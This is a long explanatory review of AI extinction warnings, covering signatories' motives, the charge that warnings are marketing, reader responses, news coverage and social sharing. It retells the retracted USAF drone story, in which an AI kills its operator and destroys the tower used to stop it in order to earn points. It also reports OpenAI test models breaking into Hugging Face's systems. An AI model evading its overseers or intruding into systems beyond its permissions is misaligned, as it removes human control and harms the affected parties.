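Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed for a class paper, *Why They're Worried*. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories. People who had no time for an interview could fill in a form. The interviewees lived on five continents and included computer scientists, law professors and company heads.

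Almost none of the signatories in Struckman and Kupiec's study had much hope of getting a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe. Struckman and Kupiec report that "a few" shared the letter's focus on existential risk, but give no exact number. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

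They were worried all the same, mostly about misinformation, fraud, people's attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the power of a few large companies. Every signatory who replied thought AI development was moving too fast. Many signed to get the attention of the public or regulators, and the neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, said nobody agrees with everything in such a document, so "you weigh it up."

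The sample is small and lopsided. About three in four of the people contacted did not reply, MIT is overrepresented, and signatories with unusual reasons may have been more eager to explain themselves. The study can't establish what share of signatories feared extinction, but it does show that signing the pause letter didn't always mean fearing it.

The Center's sentence, by contrast, mentions no harm from AI except extinction, so a person worried about jobs had a reason to sign the pause letter but little reason to sign the sentence. Brena, for example, signed the pause letter because of job losses and companies taking people's data without consent. He refused to sign the sentence partly because he thought talk of extinction distracted from such problems, and partly because he found the comparison with pandemics manipulative so soon after COVID-19. A signature on the sentence is therefore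 better evidence than one on the pause letter that the person takes extinction seriously, even though the sentence contains no demands.

A survey is a better guide to expert opinion than an open letter or a viral post because it includes people who disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78% of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That is a mild claim, and many of the experts did not know the arguments well. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. This unfamiliarity makes both agreement and disagreement among the experts weaker evidence.

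*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first with only 26.8%, just ahead of the centralisation of power, and dangerous capabilities had 21.6%. The question covered only five years, so experts who feared a later catastrophe may have chosen something else. Still, someone who had read only the open letters would probably have expected more agreement.

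Surveys miss people too, but researchers can report the response rate. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that the AI field has ways to produce evidence and is beginning to develop ways to summarise it, but has "a complete void on consensus formation". He wants NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to try methods based on those of the UN's climate panel. Letters are a poor substitute for such a process because their organisers choose the wording and the people they approach.

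### Warnings as advertising

Critics also distrust some of the names because they suspect that the heads of AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful, or to steer lawmakers away from rules that would hurt them. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the case about lawmakers in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead draw attention to future dangers, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. He points out that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 then paused. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the language of the Center's sentence and, seconds later,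 praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. She later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

That sequence fits a strategy of distraction, but also ordinary lobbying, and Kayser-Bril has no internal document showing intent. He doubts that the executives agreed on a plan and thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked.

A simpler criticism is that the warnings are advertising. *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026) observes that companies such as Anthropic regularly warn of danger and then take in tens of billions of dollars. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, complained that a wave of stories about Anthropic supposedly calling for a pause was "a lot of free marketing" for a company that wants people to overrate its software. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out the companies' difficulty: if they say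 future AI could be vastly more powerful, the obvious response is to ask why they are racing to build it.

One reply is that many of the people giving these warnings have nothing to sell. Bengio told Brownell that he was not affiliated with either of the institutes behind the 2023 letters and did not consider himself an effective altruist. Bengio and Hinton would still be on the Center's list if every company head were removed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus counters in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that independent campaigners also gave the companies "essentially free publicity" by proclaiming that the companies' systems would soon change the world. He may be right that the warnings had this effect, but people can sincerely fear a company and still give it publicity.

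Another reply is that the warnings can be bad for business. For years most leaders of the largest technology companies played down the danger, which they would have had little reason to do if talk of doom sold software. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was more hysterical than valid, and in 2023 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, compared AI to a microwave oven. In *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz describes a meeting in 2014 at which Zuckerberg urged Musk to tone down his warnings because he was worried that lawmakers would come to see companies like Facebook as harmful.

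Some people have also made sacrifices to speak out. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he did so to speak freely about the dangers, though a famous scientist in his seventies had less to lose than a junior engineer. Marcus describes how Amodei refused to let the US government use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for drones with no human in control, and how Altman then signed a contract instead. This is good evidence that Amodei will give up business for a principle, but only indirect evidence about his views on extinction, because the principle concerned how governments use AI.

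Private statements would be the best evidence of whether insiders believe their own warnings, because they have no public audience to advertise to. Axios reports that people at the leading companies spend their nights and weekends discussing whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humankind, and that to them it is "a clear reality, not hype". Reporters who depend on access may hear what insiders want them to hear, so this is only moderately strong evidence. Altman's statements are public, but they go back unusually far. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed and when he had no AI product to advertise, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. As OpenAI grew he became more cheerful, and his 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. A critic could say that he dropped the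 warnings once he no longer needed them to attract money and staff. They may equally have become a liability with investors and regulators, or he may have changed his mind.

Calls for regulation are weak evidence of whether a company is frightened or cynical. A frightened company would want rules for everyone, because slowing down alone would only help its rivals, and a cynical one would want rules that small competitors could not afford. A company's reaction to a specific rule that would soon bind it is better evidence. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. That is awkward for Altman and Hassabis, who had signed the Center's sentence a year earlier. Internal documents would be better evidence still. Plans to test extinction warnings on customers as a message would support the critics,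 while a delayed product and a memo explaining the danger would count against them.

Evidence of danger from outside the companies is also useful, because it makes their motives matter less. In July 2026, OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune reported that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion itself and had told the police, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

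On this evidence, marketing may explain some executives' statements, but it is a poor explanation of the letters as a whole. The simplest response is to give company heads' signatures very little weight, as Spence's signaling argument also implies. A self-serving warning can still be true, but readers need another reason to believe it.

### How readers react to an endorsement

Real readers don't apply Bayes' rule to a list of names. One worry is that scientists who take a public position will lose the trust of people who disagree with it. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested this with an online survey of 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half of them read that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The others read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang then compared the two groups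 separately among Biden and Trump supporters:

| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Trust that *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust that US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust that US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (not significant) |

The figures are in standard deviations, so the first is a very large effect for a short message. When Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants, the message lowered the share of Trump supporters who asked for *Nature*'s article from 37% to 23%. The endorsement did not noticeably change anyone's opinion of the candidates. Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it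 had.

Endorsing a candidate is an extreme form of advocacy, and signing an AI letter is milder. Zhang contrasts his result with a 2017 experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues, who found that scientists lost little or no credibility by arguing for particular climate policies. An open letter asking for a pause or a ban is closer to that kind of policy advocacy, at least while AI remains outside party politics. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, which used a panel of US adults from 2023 to 2025, found that attitudes to AI scientists were less politicised than attitudes to climate scientists or to scientists in general. If attitudes to AI scientists become more politicised, a letter whose best-known signatories all lean one way could produce losses like those Zhang found. Including both Bannon and Rice offers some protection against this.

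In the same study, Americans rated AI scientists lower than the other two groups, mainly because they thought AI science was having unintended consequences. This could make a warning from AI scientists more believable, since they would be admitting a problem with their own work, or it could make people less willing to listen. Where researchers work also matters. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), the sources that US adults trusted for guidance on AI safety included AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, while one in five adults trusted nobody. The institute campaigns on AI and works with many such researchers, so it has an interest in that result.

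Experiments with celebrities suggest that a famous name mainly helps a message spread. For *When Celebrities Speak* (2019), Vivi Alatas, Arun Chandrasekhar and colleagues persuaded 46 Indonesian celebrities and organisations to let the researchers post vaccination messages from their Twitter accounts at random times. Users were far more likely to like or repost a message if they could see that a celebrity had written it. The study found only suggestive evidence that the campaign changed beliefs. By analogy, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex probably did more to get the superintelligence statement noticed than to convince anyone.

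An expert's name may not add much when readers can judge the argument for themselves. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages moved opinion by almost ten percentage points, whether they were attributed to an AI or to a human expert, even though most participants believed the labels. The names may matter more for the Center's sentence, which contains no argument and so gives readers little else to judge it by.

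Researchers have done much more work on the effects of telling people that scientists agree. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* combined 43 experiments on climate change, vaccination and genetically modified food. A single message raised people's estimate of how far scientists agreed by 0.55 standard deviations, but their belief in the scientific claim by only 0.12. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) found much the same pattern among 10,527 people. In *Learning from and about scientists*, a survey experiment with 2,545 people, the perceived credibility of climate scientists, especially their skill, accounted for up to about 40% of the message's total effect.

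Messages about climate change could cite a real consensus, such as the 97% of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing it. An AI letter lists names but doesn't show what percentage of experts agree, and surveys of experts find nothing like 97% agreement about extinction. Even the climate messages had only a small effect on belief, so an AI letter should probably change people's view of what experts believe more than it changes their own beliefs.

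*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applied the method to AI in two preregistered experiments. Consensus messages made people think scientists agreed more, which led to more favourable beliefs and more hope, and these in turn increased support for AI research. The effect through hope was stronger among people who thought scientists work well together, and the effect through beliefs was stronger among those who doubted it. The messages were about AI that benefits society. A warning of extinction appeals to fear, so hope may not play the same role.

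## How newsrooms turn a letter into a story

A warning about AI usually has to get past an editor before it reaches the public, unlike the messages in consensus experiments, which researchers show to people directly. Editors reject most of what organisations send them, but several AI letters have got through easily, for reasons that journalism scholars had mostly worked out decades earlier.

### What editors look for

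*The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), by Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge, is the classic account of how editors choose stories. It examines how four Norwegian newspapers covered crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus, and lists twelve factors that help an event become news. Events are more likely to be reported if they are large, bad and easy to interpret, and if they involve powerful people. Newspapers also find it easier to report something that starts and finishes between two editions than a slow process. Galtung and Ruge give the example of a dam, which nobody reports on until the day it opens. Progress in AI is also mostly slow, and an open letter gives reporters a single event to cover.

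They also predicted that once an editor has picked a story, journalists will play up whatever made the event newsworthy, and others will do the same at each later step on the way to the reader.

In a 2001 article, Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill checked the twelve factors against more than a thousand stories in three British newspapers. They found that the list missed much of what the papers printed, such as celebrity stories and good news, and wrote a new list of ten "news values". In 2017 they expanded it to fifteen, adding "shareability" for stories that people are likely to pass on online. The table scores the Center for AI Safety's 22-word extinction statement on fourteen of these values, leaving out the news organisation's own agenda because it differs between outlets. The scores are rough judgements, with two points for a strong fit and one for a partial fit.

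| News value | Points | The May 2023 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 2 | Everyone might die |
| Magnitude | 2 | No larger harm to people is possible |
| Power elite | 2 | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Surprise | 2 | Companies' leaders warn about their own product |
| Follow-up | 2 | Came after the pause letter, Hinton's exit from Google and Altman's Senate testimony |
| Shareability | 2 | Short enough to post whole |
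| Conflict | 1 | None in the text, but critics replied at once |
| Celebrity | 1 | Altman and Grimes, but few household names |
| Relevance | 1 | Many readers had tried ChatGPT |
| Exclusivity | 0 | The press release went to everyone |
| Audio-visuals | 0 | Nothing to film |
| Drama | 0 | No unfolding events |
| Entertainment | 0 | None |
| Good news | 0 | None |

The total is 15 out of 28. The zeros for drama and pictures suggest why the story faded. A reporter who covered the statement on Tuesday had no new development to report on Wednesday, so the story was unlikely to grow into a media storm. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) considers the statement apparently the most successful effort so far to win public and media attention for AI's existential risks, while CNN complained that newsrooms treated it as just another headline. The lack of new developments helps reconcile these two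 judgements.

News values explain a story's appeal better than they predict whether it will be covered. Both pairs of researchers studied stories that newspapers had published, not those that editors had rejected. The list of fifteen values is also so long that almost any story fits several.

Bad news also appeals to newsrooms because readers click on it. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes Ryan Heath, a journalist then at Axios, who wasn't surprised that "the negative scenario gets more clicks". He also gave a more principled reason for reporting it, saying that congratulating a company on its excellent AI holds nobody to account.

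### Cheap, timely and full of important people

In *Beyond Agenda Setting* (1982), the communication scholar Oscar Gandy described press releases, briefings and ready-made quotations as "information subsidies". Someone who wants coverage does part of the reporter's work, which lowers the cost of producing the story. The organisers of an AI letter do much of this work by supplying the text, the names, several quotations and often a fresh poll. A reporter can write it up in an hour, whereas finding out whether a company tests its models properly might take months. AI companies supply similar material whenever they launch a product, with bigger budgets and far more often.

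The historian Daniel Boorstin criticised this kind of news in *The Image* (1962), where he coined the term "pseudo-event" for something people stage mainly so that the press will report it. His example was a hotel that seeks more prestige by holding a banquet for its thirtieth anniversary, with local dignitaries on the committee. Newspapers report the banquet, and the reports help make the hotel as distinguished as the banquet implied. Open letters work similarly. On 30 May 2023, several hundred people let an organisation publish their names under a warning about AI. Nothing else about AI changed that day, but the coverage made the concern look more important. A pseudo-event can still be informative, and in this case the signatories' opinions were real and many people had not known about them.

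The political scientist Lance Bennett proposed in 1990 that reporters "index" the range of opinions in their stories to the range among powerful officials. He had studied the New York Times's coverage of American funding for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. Critics got space in the paper while Congress was fighting the president over the policy, and lost it when Congress gave in. When officials agree, outsiders who disagree have trouble getting quoted.

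Bennett's idea about governments extends naturally to AI, where company heads and famous scientists play a similar part. People had been warning of extinction for years on blogs and in books, but once Hinton and Altman signed the same one-sentence warning, a reporter could present the danger as a dispute among important people. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found in *Disappointment or hype?* that only eight of 208 articles about AI from three leading American newspapers quoted activists. That gives campaigners a strong reason to collect eminent signatures instead of issuing warnings in their own names. It also explains why reporters sought out LeCun, whose fame made his disagreement newsworthy.

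### How the meaning changes

Several news outlets made the research-priorities letter of January 2015 sound more alarming than it was. Its signatories recommended "expanded research" to make AI systems do what people want, and hoped that AI might help end disease and poverty. The BBC's headline was "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", which nearly reverses the request, and the headline on the technology site CNET described experts signing a letter "to protect mankind from machines". The Daily Mail reported that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had signed a letter "warning of a robot uprising". The Financial Times was more careful, noting that the letter covered both the benefits and the dangers of AI.

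The idea of an uprising came mostly from the signatories' earlier statements. A month before the letter, Hawking had told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could "spell the end of the human race", and in October Musk had compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". A longer document attached to the letter discussed losing control of superintelligent machines as one of many research topics, so reporters had some basis for mentioning the danger, but not for presenting it as the letter's message. Galtung and Ruge predicted this exaggeration. The headlines featured Hawking, Musk and the end of humanity because these made the letter newsworthy, and left out the request for research.

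A more serious distortion followed in 2023. The Royal Aeronautical Society held a conference on air combat in London on 23 and 24 May. In a speech there, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator had to approve each strike and sometimes refused. In Hamilton's account, the drone killed the operator, whose refusals kept it from earning points. When its trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to stop it.

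The society published its highlights of the conference online on 26 May. Its writers called the episode "one simulated test" and asked in the heading whether Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, was already here. Few people noticed the passage until about 1 June, when people began to share it on social media and newsrooms reported it. Vice's headline was "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test".

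Within about a day, an Air Force spokeswoman, Ann Stefanek, told the news site Insider that the service had run no such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke". He had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military that the Air Force had never run. On 2 June the society added his correction to its page. Vice changed its headline to say he had misspoken, and the Guardian published a story on the Air Force's denial.

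Hamilton made the central mistake before any newsroom was involved. Reporters had a named colonel with a relevant title, quoted by a respectable professional society, which is better sourcing than many stories have. But a call to the Air Force before publication would probably have exposed the error. The timing may have made reporters less careful, because the drone story spread two days after the extinction statement and seemed to confirm it.

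The correction was only partly reassuring, because Hamilton added that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that such an outcome was plausible. AI researchers had already recorded many harmless cases of systems that earned points in ways their designers never intended, so the story was a reasonable illustration of a known problem even though the test it reported never took place.

Readers could check the 2015 headlines more easily than the drone story. The 2015 letter was online and took only a few minutes to read. In the drone story, the society's summary itself described a test that never took place, so reading it would not have revealed the error.

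### Counting dangerous stories

Columbia Journalism Review collected other alarmist headlines from the months after ChatGPT's release, including one in which the "Godfather of AI" warned that "AI could kill humans and there might be no way to stop it". A few well-chosen examples can make any kind of coverage look bad, so researchers have to collect articles systematically and classify them to find out how typical such stories are.

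For *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, Roe and Perkins (2023) gathered 671 headlines about AI from British news outlets between 1 January and 30 May 2023 and sorted them by theme. The largest theme was "impending danger", with 248 headlines (37%). Explanations of what AI is and does made up 26%, and headlines about its benefits only 13%. The number of headlines grew from 38 in January to 195 in May, and the outlets' politics made little difference to the themes.

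The headlines in that 37% are often less dramatic than the label "impending danger" suggests. The category covers any severe disruption to society, so the Daily Mail's "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk" counts alongside a headline about Musk's warning of "annihilation". Roe and Perkins also read only the headlines, which editors write to attract attention. A calm article may well follow an alarming headline, although people who don't open it won't see the calmer version.

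*Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) also analysed headlines but reached a different result. Vicsek and colleagues cite it as evidence that positive coverage remained dominant. The paper measured the sentiment and frequency of words, while Roe and Perkins judged what each headline was about. Its sample, from November 2022 to March 2023, also misses most of April and May, when headlines were most numerous in Roe and Perkins's sample.

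*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* examines the full text of 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, an increase of about 6.4 times, although the abstract describes it as tenfold. Software labelled the type of scene that words evoke, such as a warning, in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, and the share of labels for warnings tripled. References to leaders and to people making statements also became more common, which fits Bennett's account of reporters following elites.

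Two readers then checked 400 of the sentences about danger, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences before ChatGPT and about two thirds afterwards. In many of the rest, AI was helping against some other danger or its role was unclear. The share of sentences about very broad or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% on one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% on the other's. Still, the overall shift towards AI as the source of danger came mainly from particular dangers such as fraud and abuse. Danger-related labels made up only 2.19% of all labels in the later period, so an article that mentions danger may spend most of its length on something else. The sample ends on 31 May 2023, so it includes the pause letter but almost none of the reaction to the extinction statement.

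Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) looked at a longer period and more countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They collected 31,252 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used the language model GPT-4o to find articles that named a harm from AI, summarise each harm and assign it to one of seven types. About 40% of the articles named at least one harm. Among these, the share naming economic, social and environmental harms ranged from 25% in Israel to 45% in South Africa. The share naming deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, ranged from 31% in the United States to 39% in Australia.

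Extinction belongs to the type "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which reached at most 21% in any of the six countries. This type also includes chatbots that don't work well, and there is no separate figure for extinction. In covering it, right-leaning American outlets concentrated on AI that might annihilate humanity, while left-leaning outlets focused on weaknesses such as ChatGPT's easily broken safeguards.

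Opinion pages differ from news coverage because outsiders write much of what appears there. *Setting the AI Agenda* found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Three academics classified 32 as making no argument about risk, 31 as being about immediate risks such as biased facial recognition, and 11 as being about long-term or existential risk. Academics wrote eight of those eleven and co-wrote two more with people from industry, while politicians and campaign groups wrote none. Computer scientists also wrote none of the eleven, though they contributed more pieces overall than any other academic discipline. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers were the most likely to write about long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of the pieces. With so few articles, one frequent contributor can noticeably change how concerned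 a country appears.

### Doom, hype or both

Some critics of AI coverage think it dwells on doom. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, calls the result an "AI panic" and argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems such as discrimination. Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, acknowledged sensational stories about killer robots in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, but concluded that coverage as a whole tends to follow the industry and often takes its claims at face value.

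Nielsen's main evidence is a study of British news that J. Scott Brennen led at the institute in 2018. Nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, and industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as universities. Nielsen also cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage that concentrated on economics. Roe and Perkins also cite Brennen's 2018 work, but for the claim that British news had paid too much attention to existential threats. Both claims can be true if most articles are about products and a few very striking ones are about existential threats.

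Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides studied different periods. Most of the research behind Nielsen's view predates ChatGPT, while Roe and Perkins's headlines come from the first half of 2023. The two sides also measured different things. The research Nielsen relies on looks at whom reporters quote and what prompted the article, while Roe and Perkins look at how frightening the words are.

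The study of the three American newspapers shows how much sources matter. Vicsek and colleagues examined articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022, just before ChatGPT. Overall, 46% of the articles emphasised AI's benefits and 37% its costs. They then grouped the articles according to whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, counting university researchers who described their own systems as having one:

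| People quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Part of this gap probably comes from the choice of topic. A reporter writing about a new product will call the company that made it, and one writing about a wrongful arrest will call a lawyer. The figures suggest why coverage can be friendly to the industry without any editor intending it, since companies constantly announce products and make their own people available. They don't show that adding one critic to an article would change its tone.

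Doom and industry influence can also occur in the same story. An article that reported the company heads' support for the extinction statement without question was both alarming and uncritical of industry. A reporter who takes company heads at their word will repeat their promises to cure cancer as well as their warnings of extinction. Techdirt's *Overwhelmed By All The Generative AI Headlines?* (2023) described a "strange synergy" between people who hype what AI can do and people who spread false fears about the same abilities. Kayser-Bril suspects that journalists and politicians found existential risk easier to relate to than statistical bias. The headline about annihilation in Roe and Perkins's sample promotes a product and announces a possible catastrophe: "Elon Musk to launch ‘TruthGPT’ after warning of danger of ‘annihilation’".

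The evidence therefore supports Nielsen on routine coverage, at least up to 2022, and his opponents on the sharp rise in talk of danger in 2023. Most of the dangers discussed in these samples are about jobs, fraud, bias and misuse, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that extinction dominates AI news.

### How many stories mention extinction

The best direct count comes from a larger study by the team behind the six-country one. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, again from January 2022 to October 2024. GPT-4o found that 16,312 of them described a harm. The table gives the share of those articles that mentioned each kind of harm, along with the equivalent share of all the AI articles:

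| Kind of harm | Articles naming a harm | All AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | 1.9% | 0.7% |

By this count, about one in 36 AI articles mentioned an existential risk, or roughly 1,180 articles in nearly three years. The share that mentioned extinction may be lower, because the category also includes AI that escapes human control or starts a war. Among articles that named a harm, 9.1% of those in right-leaning outlets mentioned an existential risk, compared with 6.8% in left-leaning outlets.

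The figure is only approximate. In a test on 1,060 harms that people had already classified, GPT-4o put about 15% into plainly wrong categories. Errors at that rate matter more for small categories, because a few "societal" harms misclassified as "existential" could inflate the "existential" count considerably. The team also could not retrieve paywalled articles, so the sample is missing many from subscription newspapers. The six-country study also found that social and economic harms get far more attention, but it used the same news database over the same months, so it isn't independent confirmation.

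Before ChatGPT, the subject was even rarer in leading newspapers. Vicsek and colleagues found that only a few of the 208 articles they studied mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and just five mentioned fear of mass job losses. Reporters can also suggest catastrophe without mentioning extinction. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers, all of which commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. Whether such a comparison counts as a mention of existential risk depends on the person or program classifying the articles.

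The 27-country count stops in October 2024. More recent figures exist for one newspaper, though they measure talk of risk in general. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles for those containing both a word for AI and a word for risk. Their share of the newspaper's articles rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. The search is very broad, since it counts an article that mentions an AI company and, separately, the risk of a recession. Shen also checked whether the eighteen main topics in these articles involved harm from AI, and four did not.

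Shen then matched the remaining fourteen topics to seven types of AI risk by comparing their most common words with definitions of each type. System safety, the type that includes the most extreme dangers, got no weight in any topic. Yet the Journal had published stories about these dangers, including one about a "Godfather of AI" who was as worried as ever about human extinction. The method sets weak matches to zero, so it would miss a few articles on extinction among the many on data centres, jobs and regulation. The result suggests that extinction had not become a regular subject for the paper by the end of 2025, but it is weaker evidence that the paper ignored it.

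These counts all end before September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that millions of people discovered that month that leading AI researchers routinely calculate the risk of human extinction.

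## Why alarming posts travel on social platforms

Newspapers seldom mention extinction, but a post on a social platform can reach a large audience without an editor choosing it. How far it spreads depends on what readers click and share, how the platform's software orders their feeds, and how many followers the author and the sharers have. Any of these can produce a very high view count, so it is easy to misjudge which one did. If a film star's frightening post spreads widely, the cause may be its frightening content, the platform's software or the star's large following.

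Nearly all the research on these causes used posts or headlines about topics other than AI, mostly politics and health. Four of the studies below covered posts about AI, and only one of those covered a warning, the pause letter of March 2023. The other findings may well apply to AI warnings, but none of the studies tested that.

### What people click and what they share

Some of the best evidence on clicking comes from Upworthy, an American website that became famous for clickbait. Between January 2013 and April 2015, it randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these tests, covering 53,699 headlines. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional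 positive word lowered it by 1.0%. Each test used a single story, so the subject can't explain the difference, though headlines with more negative words may have differed in other ways.

The effect is small. Visitors clicked on a headline 1.39% of the time on average, so one more negative word would raise that to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks for every 10,000 displays.

Robertson and colleagues also expected frightening words to attract clicks, but a one-standard-deviation increase in the proportion of fear words lowered the odds of a click by 0.7%. Sad words raised the odds by about as much, angry words made no clear difference, and moral words lowered them. This doesn't fit well with the idea that extinction warnings spread simply because they frighten people. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more for sharing, because sharing is public, unlike clicking.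 People choose what to share partly to protect their reputation or to show which group they belong to.

*Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers* (2026), a study of TikTok videos about food, found a similar split between reach and sharing. The median video that stirred up fear of some food had 1,033 views, compared with 2,741 for other food videos. But viewers shared the frightening videos at 2.3 times the rate, or 1.7 times after adjusting for differences such as length and number of views. Discussion of the frightening videos also lasted longer, with half of the comments arriving within 1.8 days, compared with 1.0 day for the other videos.

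The best-known research on wording and sharing concerns moral emotion. William Brady and colleagues studied tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change in *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks* (2017). They found that each word that is both moral and emotional, such as "kill", "protest" or "compassion", was associated with about 20% more retweets. A post saying that AI could kill everyone contains one of these words.

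Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, applied the same method to six other sets of tweets, on subjects such as COVID-19, the #MeToo movement and Brexit. They found the effect in only two of them, and in the COVID-19 tweets it disappeared once they controlled for the same factors as Brady's team. They then counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet, a deliberately absurd measure that nobody thinks influences retweeting. More of these letters went with more retweets in four of the six sets, and in five of the six the letters predicted retweets better than moral-emotional words did. Burton and colleagues concluded that large collections of posts can produce convincing but meaningless correlations.

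They also showed how much the results depend on the researcher's decisions. A typical tweet gets no retweets and a few get 100,000, so it is unclear whether to treat the most popular tweets as outliers or as the thing to explain. Different defensible choices produced positive, negative and null results.

Brady later repeated the study with 849,266 new messages and found that each moral-emotional word went with 15% more shares. The same paper, *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (2025), pooled 27 studies from five laboratories and found an average increase of 12%, with a margin of error from 6% to 19%. The pooled result is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to certain datasets, but it combines correlations, so it doesn't show that the words cause the sharing. *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes*, by Brady and Jay Van Bavel, gives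 better evidence of causation. In its five experiments with 2,498 people, adding moral-emotional language to political messages made participants more inclined to share them. The researchers measured what people said they would share, which may differ from what they do. The effect is probably real but smaller than the well-known 20% estimate.

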